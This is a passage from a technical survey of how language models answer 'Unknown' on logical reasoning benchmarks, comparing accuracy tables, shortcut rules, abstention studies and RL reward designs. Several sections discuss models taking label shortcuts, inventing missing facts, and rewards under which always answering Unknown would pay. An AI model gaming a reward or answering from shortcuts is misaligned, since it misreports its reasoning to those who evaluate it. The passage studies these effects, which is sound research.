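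The program uses the conclusion as the question for a True item and the conclusion's negation for a False item. For an Unknown item, which JustLogic labels Uncertain, it picks a different sentence on the same topic from the database. In the fertilizer example, that could be a sentence about who buys fertilizers, to which the premises are irrelevant. Every prompt lists and defines the three labels.

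The test set has 1,050 items: 32.8% True, 32.3% False and 34.9% Unknown. Because of limited access, the researchers ran OpenAI's o1 on only 70 items, and ran DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and the imitating model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, on 350. In the table below, the three accuracy columns are their figures, and the last three columns are calculated from those figures and how often each model answered Unknown. Provable items are those labelled True or False. The last column includes any unreadable answers.

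| Model | Items | True | False | Unknown | Precision on Unknown | Provable items called Unknown | Provable items otherwise wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,050 | 25.3 | 32.7 | 94.3 | 49% | 53% | 18% |
| Llama3-8B | 1,050 | 58.1 | 46.6 | 67.8 | 68% | 17% | 30% |
| Llama3-70B | 1,050 | 54.9 | 40.1 | 96.2 | 60% | 35% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 1,050 | 56.7 | 45.1 | 92.9 | 59% | 35% | 14% |
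| Qwen 14B (imitates R1) | 350 | 49.2 | 46.5 | 91.8 | 53% | 38% | 14% |
| o1-mini | 350 | 48.4 | 46.5 | 93.6 | 50% | 43% | 9% |
| o1 | 70 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 95.2 | 57% | 31% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 350 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 95.5 | 69% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,050 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 93.7 | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,050 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 78% | 15% | under 1% |

GPT-4o's results show how the calculated columns are derived. It got 92.9% of the 367 Unknown items right, which is 341. It answered Unknown on 55.3% of all 1,050 items, or 581 times, so its precision is 341/581, or 59%. The other 240 Unknown answers were on provable items, which is 35% of the 683 provable items.

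The percentages for o1 and R1, which were tested on fewer items, imply that 21 of o1's 70 items (30%) and 110 of R1's 350 (31%) were Unknown. Assuming the full test set's 34.9% instead would overstate precision, giving 66% for o1 and 77% for R1. Precision drops when Unknown items are rarer, even if the model behaves the same, so the share of provable items called Unknown is the safer column for comparing models.

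### Where the stronger models gained

Every model did best on Unknown. Nine of the ten scored between 91% and 97% on that label, which left the newer models little room to improve. GPT-5.5 answered 243 more items correctly than GPT-4o, and 233 of those were provable. When GPT-5.5 fails on a provable item, it almost always answers Unknown. It did so about 100 times, compared with 240 for GPT-4o, and chose the wrong determinate label at most twice, compared with 95 times for GPT-4o. A solver that never invents a proof but sometimes misses one would behave this way, and an outcome reward favours that behaviour on a set with this mix of labels.

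R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same pattern less strongly, but reasoning training doesn't guarantee it. The Qwen model trained by imitation and o1-mini called more provable items Unknown than GPT-4o did. The figure for o1 rests on 15 of 49 items, too few to distinguish it from GPT-4o. In the responses Chen and colleagues read, o1 often wrote less on arguments with five to seven inferences than on those with three or four. On the longest arguments it answered Unknown 90% of the time. It apparently answered Unknown on hard items without working them through, as the models in Canoğlu and Qara's study did.

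The precision column alone is misleading for Llama3-8B, whose precision is about as high as R1's but whose overall accuracy is only 57.8%. It reaches that precision by answering Unknown less often than the other models, but in doing so it gives 30% of provable items the wrong determinate label and misses a third of the Unknown items.

### How much the Unknown items test

The way JustLogic generates its Unknown items makes most of them identifiable without reasoning. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple rule that answers Unknown if the statement doesn't occur in the premises, and otherwise chooses True or False according to whether the wording is negative. Given the generator's record of which sentence is which, this rule scores 79.6%, higher than seven of the ten models. It gets 94.6% of the Unknown items right, about the same as the models do. A version that compares only the text scores 71.8%.

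The wording of the statement is a separate clue to the label. The program puts nearly all True and False statements inside a phrase such as "the claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of Unknown ones. A rule that doesn't use the premises can therefore separate Unknown from the other labels 84.6% of the time.

So a score of 95% on Unknown is poor evidence that a model can establish that premises neither prove nor disprove a conclusion. The model may only have detected that the statement is unrelated to the premises, which doesn't take the exhaustive search that "Anna is quick" requires.

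The drop in wrong Unknown answers is more robust. A model could avoid them by noticing that the statement occurs in the premises, but it would still have to choose between True and False. Choosing by the wording, as the rule does, mixes up True and False on about 28% of provable items. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made that mistake on 5% or 6% of them and GPT-5.5 on almost none, so they must have been finding proofs. Chen and colleagues also rescored the models only on the items the rule gets wrong, about nine in ten of which are provable. GPT-5.5 scored 83.2% on these, Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.8%, R1 66.2% and GPT-4o 55.1%.

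### Unknown items that share the premises' vocabulary

Unknown is not the easy label on other benchmarks. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,880 generated problems, divided equally among True, False and Unknown, with chains of 5 to 20 steps. Its Unknown problems are made in two ways. In the first, the premises might prove that Anna is either quick or patient, without settling which, and the conclusion is that she is quick. In the second, the premises might establish that nurses are trained and that Anna is trained, and the conclusion is that she is a nurse. In both cases, the conclusion's words appear in the premises, so the shortcut that works on JustLogic would fail.

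Zheng and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which did better on True items than on False or Unknown ones. In JustLogic, every model did worse on True than on Unknown. The most obvious reason for the reversal is how the Unknown items were constructed. It may not be the only one, because the benchmarks also differ in argument length and Zheng and colleagues added irrelevant rules as distractors.

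Results are similar on ProofWriter, whose Unknown questions also reuse the vocabulary of the premises. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters did best on False, then True, and worst on Unknown. The model's main error was answering True or False on Unknown items. A prompt that mixed logical symbols into the reasoning helped on all three labels, mainly by reducing that error.

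*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes that are typical of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on FOLIO. The model answers False because the premises fail to prove the conclusion, as if the closed-world assumption held, and it answers Unknown when the premises rule the conclusion out.

*Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate newer models' precision on Unknown across 204 FOLIO items. The prompt asked for a label with no written reasoning, and told the model to use Unknown only when the premises leave both sides possible. GPT-5.2 got 61 of the 69 Unknown items right, but also answered Unknown on 56 of the 135 provable ones, so its precision was 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 56 right but answered Unknown on 98 provable items, so its precision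 was 36%. Always answering Unknown would give 34%, because that is the share of items labeled Unknown. Claude's 81% accuracy on Unknown items therefore reflects almost no ability to tell which items are undecided, at least without written reasoning.

Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct. The researchers gave the models FOLIO's logical formulas instead of its sentences, and the formulas contain many errors. If an error makes the proof fail, Unknown is the correct answer to the problem the model received. According to *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), an automatic solver's answer from the original formulas differs from FOLIO's label on 18% of items. At that rate, about 37 of the 204 items would have a doubtful label. Even if Unknown were correct on all 37 and had been marked wrong each time, 19 of GPT-5.2's 56 errors and 61 of Claude's 98 would remain.

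Huang, Hou and colleagues then tried to reduce the models' wrong Unknown answers. They asked each model about both the statement and its negation, and asked again whenever it answered Unknown. GPT-5.2's wrong Unknowns fell from 56 to 49, and it kept all its correct ones. Claude's fell from 98 to 72, but it also lost 8 of its 56 correct ones. Discouraging Unknown answers can thus lower accuracy on that label even when it is done through prompting and overall accuracy rises, as it did for both models.

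### Differences besides reinforcement learning

The JustLogic comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 are about two years apart and presumably differ in size, training data and much else. Chen and colleagues did not test the model from which DeepSeek trained R1. The nearest to matched pairs are OpenAI models of similar rank. GPT-4o-mini called 53% of provable items Unknown, compared with 43% for o1-mini, and GPT-4o called 35% Unknown, compared with 31% for o1. Both differences are in the direction one would expect if reasoning training reduced needless Unknowns, but the second could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI has not disclosed how closely the models in each pair are related.

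Some of the advantage may also come from searching for longer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o generate three possible next steps at each point and pick the best, which raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 71.4% with no further training. That is close to o1's 72.9%. They give no breakdown by label for this experiment, so the gain could have come from fewer needless Unknowns or fewer wrong determinate answers.

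DeepSeek trained the Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning on solutions that R1 had written, without reinforcement learning. It labeled 38% of provable items Unknown, compared with 20% for R1. Because R1 is also far larger, this gap does not show that imitation is worse than reinforcement learning at teaching a model when to answer Unknown.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more closely matched models and appears to reach the opposite conclusion from JustLogic. It reports that reasoning fine-tuning made models 24% worse at abstaining on questions with no definite answer.

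Their benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes both answerable questions and more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, such as who will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or leave out necessary details, such as the patient's history in a medical question. For maths and science, the researchers took three existing test sets and deleted everything before the final question, leaving prompts such as "How many bolts in total does it take?" They also included UMWP, the set of word problems that Shi and colleagues used.

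A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each final answer abstains. It counts "I don't know", a request for clarification, a correction of a false premise or a clear caveat as abstaining. It was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. Its instructions include whether the question is answerable, with a note that this information may be unreliable. That could bias it towards finding that a model responded appropriately, though presumably for both models in a pair.

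The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The table shows this share and the accuracy on answerable questions, averaged across datasets, for five pairs of models.

| Comparison | What separates the two | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → R1-distilled Llama 70B | Imitation of R1 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.66 → 0.46 |
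| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | Imitation of worked solutions | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.71 → 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after its last stage | Reinforcement learning | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.51 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after its last stage | Reinforcement learning | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | Not fully public | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.66 |

The 24% is the average drop in percentage points across the top two rows, where abstention fell by 20 and 28 points. The relative decline was about a third. Both reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, so these rows show the effect of imitation, as do the results for the distilled Qwen in JustLogic.

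The Tülu 3 rows come closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers of this open model family released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards on maths and instruction-following, lowered abstention by one or two points at both model sizes. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that such rewards harm abstention, but the decline is much smaller than the one Shi and colleagues measured after maths training.

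A small decline here doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless. Tülu's accuracy also changed by at most a point, so this stage may have changed the model little overall. The larger decline after imitation doesn't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning either, because it may have taught R1 to always answer, and the distilled model may have picked up that habit from R1's solutions. Comparing R1 with its base model would help settle this, but Kirichenko and colleagues tested only the distilled version.

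### Why the two benchmarks seem to disagree

JustLogic and AbstentionBench conflict much less on two models they both include, GPT-4o and o1. From GPT-4o to o1, accuracy on Unknown in JustLogic rises from 92.9% to 95.2%, and abstention in AbstentionBench falls from 69% to 66%. The first difference is meaningless because o1's JustLogic sample has only 21 Unknown items, and the second is small. Neither benchmark gives much reason to think that o1 differs from GPT-4o in recognizing undecided questions.

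A model that became more willing to commit to an answer could gain a lot on JustLogic but would mostly lose on AbstentionBench. The gains on JustLogic come from provable items that models no longer call Unknown. AbstentionBench had few such errors to correct because precision was already close to 1 on most datasets, meaning that when a model abstained, the question was usually unanswerable.

Whether the prompt offers Unknown as an answer probably matters too. JustLogic defines it as one of three labels. The multiple-choice examples that Kirichenko and colleagues print from their maths and science sets offer only four specific answers. In one, the task is to find how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down, without the ladder's length or any other speed. The reasoning model s1.1 flags the missing length, tries several values, and then picks one of the four options. The judge is given only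 the final answer, so doubts in the reasoning don't count towards the score.

Kirichenko and colleagues partly tested this by adding a general instruction to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little loss of precision. This supports the idea that the models could recognise more unanswerable questions than their answers revealed. It doesn't establish that a listed label would remove the gap between the two kinds of model, since the instruction changed several things at once. Shi and colleagues' results also show that permission to abstain isn't enough by itself.

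Models don't always need a listed "Unknown" option to abstain. o1 abstained about 95% of the time on the grade-school maths problems with their context deleted, and between 60% and 78% of the time on the harder maths and science sets. The difference may depend on how easily a model can fill in the missing information. "How many bolts in total does it take?" should be obviously unanswerable, but s1.1 interpreted it as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered one million. JustLogic makes this kind of invention less likely because its prompt forbids outside knowledge and, in its Unknown items, the statement has no connection to the premises. An Unknown item from QMFOL would be a harder test, since a model could wrongly assume the one fact that completes a proof.

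Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find a real proof, but also to invent missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the length by interrupting s1.1 after between 512 and 4,096 tokens and making it answer. With more reasoning, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained less often on the unanswerable word problems from UMWP, and its abstention did not improve on the grade-school set. The distilled Llama followed a similar pattern on the harder maths and science sets. Each model's weights were the same at every length, so differences in training can't explain these changes, although training is what makes a model write at such length. Results were mixed for o1, whose reasoning length users can only influence through an effort setting. On the science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

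## Training on deduction problems that include Unknown: RuleReasoner and Proof-R1

Two research groups trained small open models on deduction problems that include Unknown as a possible answer. This isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than comparing finished models does. One group rewarded only the final answer, and the other also rewarded valid steps. Overall accuracy rose in both studies, but neither group reported accuracy by label. A few scores are so high that the trained model must be good at predicting Unknown. The other scores are consistent with almost any change in accuracy on that label.

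### RuleReasoner's training data

*RuleReasoner* (Liu, Li and Zheng, 2025) trained the 4B and 8B base versions of Qwen3 on RuleCollection-32K, a combination of eight existing datasets. The paper reports 28,573 training problems and 2,586 test problems in the collection.

| Dataset | Training problems | Test problems | Label for undecided statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 7,997 | 500 | Unknown |
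| LogicNLI | 8,000 | 500 | Neutral |
| FOLIO | 1,208 | 242 | Unknown |
| ProntoQA | 8,000 | 500 | None (True or False) |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 1,636 | 410 | None |
| Logical Deduction (ordering objects) | 1,200 | 300 | None |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 268 | 67 | None |
| LogiQA (reading and logic) | 264 | 67 | None |

The three datasets with a label for undecided problems supply 60% of the training problems. Liu and colleagues don't say how many of these are undecided. They drew their ProofWriter problems at random from a larger set that is split roughly equally among three labels, so their sample should have a similar split. LogicNLI has a fourth label, for statements that the premises both prove and refute. If a third of the ProofWriter and FOLIO problems and a quarter of the LogicNLI ones are undecided, Unknown is the correct answer to about 18% of all the training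 problems.

The reward is +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise, which under GRPO has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. The researchers sampled 64 rollouts per question and dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

### A sampling rule that balances tasks

RuleReasoner's main novelty is its choice of training problems. After each step, the algorithm computes the average reward $\bar r_s$ for each dataset and blends it with the previous estimate. It then gives the dataset a weight that grows as the blended reward $\tilde r_s$ falls. With the settings for the 8B model,

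$$\tilde r_s = 0.5\,\tilde r_{s-1} + 0.5\,\bar r_s, \qquad w_s = e^{(1-\tilde r_s)/0.5} + 0.1 .$$

Each dataset's share of the next batch is its weight divided by the sum of all eight weights. A dataset with a blended reward of 0.9 has a weight of 1.32, and one with a blended reward of 0.4 has a weight of 3.42, so the algorithm draws 2.6 times as many problems from the second. AR-LSAT, the hardest dataset, contains 6% of the training problems but made up nearly 20% of each batch after step 120.

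The rule doesn't distinguish between labels, so ProofWriter gets the same weight whether the model's errors are spread evenly across them or fall mostly on Unknown items. If the rule draws more ProofWriter problems, the mix of labels stays the same.

The rule can even reduce practice on Unknown. If the algorithm drew equally from all eight datasets, undecided problems would make up about 11% of each batch, compared with 18% under sampling by size. Drawing more from AR-LSAT would lower that share further. The lower share matters less for guessing, because the problem's format shows the model whether Unknown is a possible answer. The incentive to guess therefore depends on the label mix within each dataset.

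Liu and colleagues negated some ProntoQA questions at random so that the model couldn't succeed by always answering True, but they describe no similar step for Unknown. A small change to their algorithm would treat each label within a dataset as a separate task, but this could backfire. If the model did badly on Unknown, the algorithm would keep raising the share of undecided problems. Once that share passed one half, always answering Unknown would earn more reward than any determinate answer.

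### Accuracy after RuleReasoner training

The table gives overall accuracy on the three datasets that have a label for undecided statements. All the models except o1 and the 4B model start from Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogicNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleReasoner-8B | 97.0 | 84.7 | 70.4 |
| RuleReasoner-4B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 66.6 |
| GRPO without the sampling rule | 96.4 | 72.3 | 66.6 |
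| SFT on long worked solutions | 89.2 | 83.4 | 76.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | 91.0 | 77.0 | 60.0 |

Even without a breakdown by label, the ProofWriter result limits how poorly the model could have done on Unknown. An accuracy of 97.0% on 500 problems means 15 errors. If a third of the problems (about 167) are undecided and all 15 errors fell on those, the model would still get 91% of them right. If instead all 15 were provable problems that it called Unknown, its precision on Unknown would be 92%. The same reasoning gives at least 89% accuracy on Unknown for plain GRPO. So a model trained only on final answers can learn to predict Unknown well, at least on new problems from the generator that made its training data.

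This is weak evidence about the direction of change, because Liu and colleagues report the untrained model's score only as an average over all eight datasets, 27.4%. The scores on the other two datasets also leave room for more errors on Unknown. If FOLIO's labels were equally common, a model with 84.7% accuracy overall could score as low as 54% on Unknown. On LogicNLI, the model makes enough errors that it could have missed every neutral item.

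ProverQA is a better test of whether the skill carries over, because Liu and colleagues kept it out of training. RuleReasoner-8B scored 76.6% on its 1,500 problems. The untrained model scored 13.4% in their tables, but the 48.4-point gain stated in the text implies about 28%. Both figures are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer or made systematic errors. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from better formatting. If the three labels are equally common, RuleReasoner-8B must have got at least about 30% of the Uncertain items right to score 76.6%.

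One of their side experiments bears on the worry that maths training suppresses Unknown. Using GRPO without the sampling rule, the researchers trained the 8B model on past problems from the AIME, a maths competition whose problems always have an answer. Accuracy on ProverQA rose from 13.4% to 38.8%. Training on the rule collection alone gave 73.6%, and training on both gave 80.4%. If the three labels are equally common, a model that never answers Uncertain can score at most 66.7%, so the model trained on both must have got at least 41% of the Uncertain items right. Adding maths problems therefore didn't stop the model from answering Uncertain, though its accuracy on those items could still have fallen while accuracy on the other two labels rose.

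The printed examples include changes in both directions. In a ProofWriter problem, Dave is cold, cold things are green, green things are smart, and smart things are furry. Before training, the model answered Unknown, reasoning that Dave couldn't be both furry and blue because furry things are white. After training, it followed the chain to the correct answer, True. In a ProverQA problem, a sheep with fine fleece is prized by farmers or produces quality wool, and Tommy has fine fleece but isn't prized. The model's answer changed from Uncertain to True, which was also correct.

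In the third example, by contrast, Colten is coordinated and good-natured and has good intentions, and the question is whether he is lovable. The untrained model inferred that he was from what people generally find lovable. The trained model correctly answered Uncertain, but checking whether the word "lovable" appears in the premises would have been enough to get this answer, because it doesn't. Most of JustLogic's Unknown items can be solved with the same kind of vocabulary check.

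The trained model got one LogicNLI problem wrong by stopping too soon. The facts state that Brock is unable and that Silas is light, and one rule says that Silas is light only if Brock is not unable. The premises therefore prove both that Brock is unable and that he is not, so the fourth label applies. The model found "Brock is unable" among the facts and answered that the premises prove it, without looking for a proof of the opposite.

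### Rewarding valid steps

An outcome reward can raise accuracy without making the model rely on its written reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 generated tasks. On 19 of them, the final answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. When they cut the reasoning short on such tasks, the model often gave the same answer. For a three-label problem, this would mean the model had picked Unknown before searching for a proof.

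Process rewards are meant to prevent this by checking the steps. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, Proof-R1, and uses it to train four models on ProverQA. The model receives each premise both in English and as a logical formula. After free-form reasoning, it writes a list of formal steps, each with a conclusion, the earlier statements it depends on, and the inference rule it uses. The last step selects one of the answer options.

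To check a step, an automatic solver looks for a situation in which the stated dependencies are all true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, the step is valid. Take the claim that Anna is quick, based on her being trained and on the rule that trained and rested people are quick. The solver would find a consistent situation in which she is trained but neither rested nor quick, so the step fails. A step earns:

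- 0 if it is malformed.
- 0.1 if it is well formed but its conclusion doesn't follow from its dependencies.
- 0.3 if the conclusion follows, but the step names the wrong rule or makes no progress, for instance by repeating an earlier conclusion.
- 1 if it passes every check.

Later steps can build only on premises and conclusions that have passed. The algorithm subtracts a running average of recent rewards for the same inference rule, since some rules are harder to apply than others. It also rewards a correct final answer, but only the steps the answer depends on receive this reward, so correct facts about another character in the story get none of it.

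*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, which trained on ProverQA without its Uncertain items, uses a coarser reward. A whole response earns 1 if its answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but at least one step fails, 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right, and 0 otherwise. According to *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), LogicReward instead uses a solver to check complete responses and turns the verified ones into data for supervised fine-tuning and for training on pairs of better and worse responses.

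### What the verifier can check when the answer is Unknown

Proof-R1 defines the correct answer as an option that follows from the premises. This works for "Alonzo harms animals" and "Alonzo does not harm animals", whose formulas are a statement and its negation. It does not work for the third option in Zhang and colleagues' example, that it is uncertain whether Alonzo harms animals. That option is about what the premises can prove, which no formula about Alonzo and animals expresses.

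The paper doesn't specify which formula is assigned to the Uncertain option. If the formula is always true, such as "Alonzo harms animals or he does not", the last step passes the solver's check on every problem, including those with a definite answer. If the formula can't be proved, the last step fails even when Uncertain is correct. The definition might also mean that Uncertain is never the correct answer in the training data. Proof-R1's data would then be among the training sets in which Unknown never earns a reward. The paper gives no label counts that would settle this, and Uncertain is not the correct answer in any of its four case studies.

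A more basic problem is that the verifier checks only the steps the model wrote. An Unknown answer is wrong if the model overlooked a proof, and checking the written steps can't detect a missing proof. A response that gives three valid steps and stops just short of the conclusion gets full credit for all three.

The weights are large enough for this to matter. Zhang and colleagues subtract the running average, which they keep between 0.3 and 0.7, and multiply the result by 3, so a fully valid step has a verification advantage of 0.9 to 2.1. If half of the rollouts in a group are correct, a wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −1. A valid step that supports a wrong Uncertain answer then has a total advantage between −0.1 and +1.1, before some further adjustments in the algorithm. If the answer doesn't depend on the step, the step keeps its full verification advantage. Training therefore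 still penalises the final answer but mostly encourages the steps that led up to it. Canoğlu and Qara often saw this combination of valid steps and a wrong Uncertain answer.

The checks could still reduce wrong Unknowns indirectly, because a model that makes more valid steps will finish more proofs. In one case study, untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct establishes a fact that would settle the question but doesn't use it, and answers Uncertain. The trained model combines that fact with another and reaches the correct negative conclusion.

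An item is undecided when two situations are consistent with the premises, one in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. For "Anna is quick", she could be trained, rested and quick, or trained, not rested and not quick. A reward could require the model to describe both situations, and a solver could check them. Zhang and colleagues already used a program that constructs such situations, though only to confirm their verifier's judgments. It found 4,304 counterexamples to invalid steps.

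*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the three labels explicitly but leaves the same gap. Its model reasons separately for each answer. It tries to prove the conclusion, then tries to prove its negation, and finally argues that the information is insufficient. Lean, a program for verifying formal proofs, checks the first two, and valid proofs earn a reward. The argument for Unknown earns a reward for matching the correct label and agreeing with the rest of the response, but nothing checks whether it is sound. If all proof attempts fail at test time, the system uses the label that the model chose after weighing the three arguments, rather than defaulting to Unknown. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 1.8 to 6.4 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline's, depending on the model.

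A different reward might encourage the thorough search needed to answer Unknown correctly. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) gives credit for a step if it is valid, consistent with the reasoning so far, and not already implied by earlier accepted steps. A model that kept earning this reward until nothing new followed would have searched exhaustively. The experiments can't show whether the reward affects predictions of Unknown, because they used ZebraLogic, AR-LSAT and Knights and Knaves, whose answers are determinate. On ZebraLogic, accuracy was up to 15 points higher than with the best outcome-only reward.

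### Proof-R1 on other benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested their ProverQA-trained models on FOLIO and ProofWriter without further training. They sampled three responses per problem and reported the average accuracy. The SFT models learned by imitating verified proofs for ProverQA problems.

| Model | Test | Untrained | SFT | Proof-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FOLIO | 49.67 | 58.17 | 62.75 |
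| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ProofWriter | 48.67 | 50.22 | 67.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | FOLIO | 88.89 | 85.62 | 90.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | ProofWriter | 80.89 | 82.22 | 94.89 |

The FOLIO test has only 51 problems. Qwen2.5 gave 20 more correct responses out of 153 after training, and Qwen3 gave three more. With so few problems, chance could account for most of the first gain and all of the second. The ProofWriter percentages are consistent with a test of 150 problems, and both models' gains on it are probably real. Imitation barely helped on ProofWriter, so the gains there required more than practice in the proof format.

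The untrained Qwen2.5 scores may be artificially low because the model had to write its answer as a list of formal steps. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a Qwen2.5-7B that reasoned in ordinary language scored 59.48% on FOLIO and 63.32% on ProofWriter without additional training. Those tests used different problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but from those baselines Proof-R1's gains would be about 3 and 4 points instead of 13 and 19.

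It is also unclear how much the step rewards contributed, because Zhang and colleagues compared Proof-R1 with ordinary GRPO on ProverQA but not on FOLIO or ProofWriter. On the hard part of ProverQA, removing the step checks lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 44.89% to 37.86% and Qwen3's from 92.63% to 90.28%. The checks therefore seem to help on the kind of problem used in training, particularly with the weaker model, but these results don't show whether they help on Unknown items.

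### What an overall gain leaves open

If True, False and Unknown are equally common, overall accuracy is the average of the three per-label accuracies. Qwen2.5's gain of 18.66 points on ProofWriter then means that the changes on the three labels add up to

$$\Delta_{\text{True}} + \Delta_{\text{False}} + \Delta_{\text{Unknown}} = 3 \times 18.66 \approx 56 \text{ points}.$$

Unknown could have risen by 56 points while True and False stayed level. It could also have stayed level while they each rose by 28, or fallen by 20 while they each rose by 38.

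The same rise in overall accuracy, from 48.67% to 67.33%, could come from very different models. Suppose the untrained model often got stuck and answered Unknown, so that it got 86% of the Unknown items right but only 30% of the True and 30% of the False ones. Better proofs could change these scores to 66%, 68% and 68%, a 20-point drop on Unknown. Or suppose the untrained model often invented proofs, and got 63% on both True and False but 20% on Unknown. If training only stopped it from inventing proofs on undecided problems, accuracy on Unknown would rise to 76% with no change on the other labels.

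If we again assume that the three labels are equally common, the overall accuracy after training sets a minimum for accuracy on Unknown. Accuracy on each of the other two labels can't exceed 100%, so accuracy on Unknown must be at least three times the overall accuracy minus 200 points. The table applies this limit to each result.

| Model | Test | Overall accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy on Unknown after training | Possible change on Unknown |
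|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Proof-R1 | FOLIO | 49.67 → 62.75 | 0 | −100 to +100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Proof-R1 | ProofWriter | 48.67 → 67.33 | 2 | −98 to +100 |
| Qwen3-8B, Proof-R1 | FOLIO | 88.89 → 90.85 | 73 | −27 to +33 |
| Qwen3-8B, Proof-R1 | ProofWriter | 80.89 → 94.89 | 85 | −15 to +57 |

The extreme values are implausible, but they show how little we can infer from the Qwen2.5 scores. The limits are much tighter for Qwen3-8B on ProofWriter. If a third of those problems are undecided, the trained model gets at least 85% of the undecided ones right, so its accuracy on them can't have fallen by more than 15 points. That would be impressive if Uncertain was never a correct answer in training, because the model would have kept or gained a skill that training never rewarded.

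The equal shares are an assumption, because Zhang and colleagues don't give label counts for any of their test sets. If only a fifth of the ProofWriter problems were undecided, the guaranteed accuracy on them would fall to 74%. If none were, the result would not measure accuracy on Unknown.

### Three attempts at a three-way question

Zhang and colleagues also report how often at least one of the three responses to a problem is correct. This score, called pass@3, makes weak models look better than they are when there are only three answers. A model that picks a label at random is wrong two times in three, so its chance of getting at least one of three attempts right is

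$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{19}{27} \approx 70.4\%.$$

Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 72.55% of FOLIO problems and 69.33% of ProofWriter problems in at least one of three attempts (pass@3), about the same as random guessing would. But its average accuracy per attempt was about 49%, compared with 33.3% for random guessing, so it wasn't guessing at random. Instead, it tended to repeat its mistakes. It failed all three attempts on 31% of ProofWriter problems, compared with the 14% expected if every attempt at every problem had the same independent 48.67% chance of success. Defaulting to one label on problems it couldn't solve would produce this pattern, but the score doesn't show which label that was.

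After Proof-R1 training, pass@3 rose to 84.31% on FOLIO and 90.67% on ProofWriter, well above the guessing level. SFT reached the same 84.31% on FOLIO but only 68.67% on ProofWriter. The higher scores don't establish that a model recognises undecided problems, because a model that answered True, False and Unknown once each would score 100% on pass@3.

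## GRPO on data that is half unanswerable

Neither RuleReasoner nor Proof-R1 reports accuracy by label. In November 2025, another group published separate results for answerable and unanswerable items, before and after training. They used GRPO to train three small Qwen models on two generated datasets, GraphLA and GraphLI, in which about half of the items have no answer. On GraphLA, all three models ended up answering "Unknown" to every question. On GraphLI, one model improved on both kinds of item, one improved only on answerable items, and one gained about as much on answerable items as it lost on unanswerable ones.

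### GraphLA: chains of prices

A GraphLA problem states the price of one dish and gives equations that each link the prices of two dishes. The model must give the price of another dish or answer "Unknown". For example, a crab cake costs 17 dollars, and two crab cakes cost 286 dollars less than eight bowls of ramen, so a bowl of ramen costs 40 dollars. Ten bowls of ramen and four burritos together cost 556 dollars, so a burrito costs 39 dollars. Without the equation that links crab cakes to ramen, the price of a burrito cannot be determined, and the correct answer is "Unknown".

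Those equations come from a full-sized problem with 15 dishes and 14 equations, where finding the price in question takes nine such steps. The equations provide only one route between any two dishes, so one arithmetic error usually makes the answer wrong, and a model can't work around a missing equation. The problems' reasoning depth ranges from 5 to 14. The researchers made half of them unanswerable by altering one link in the chain.

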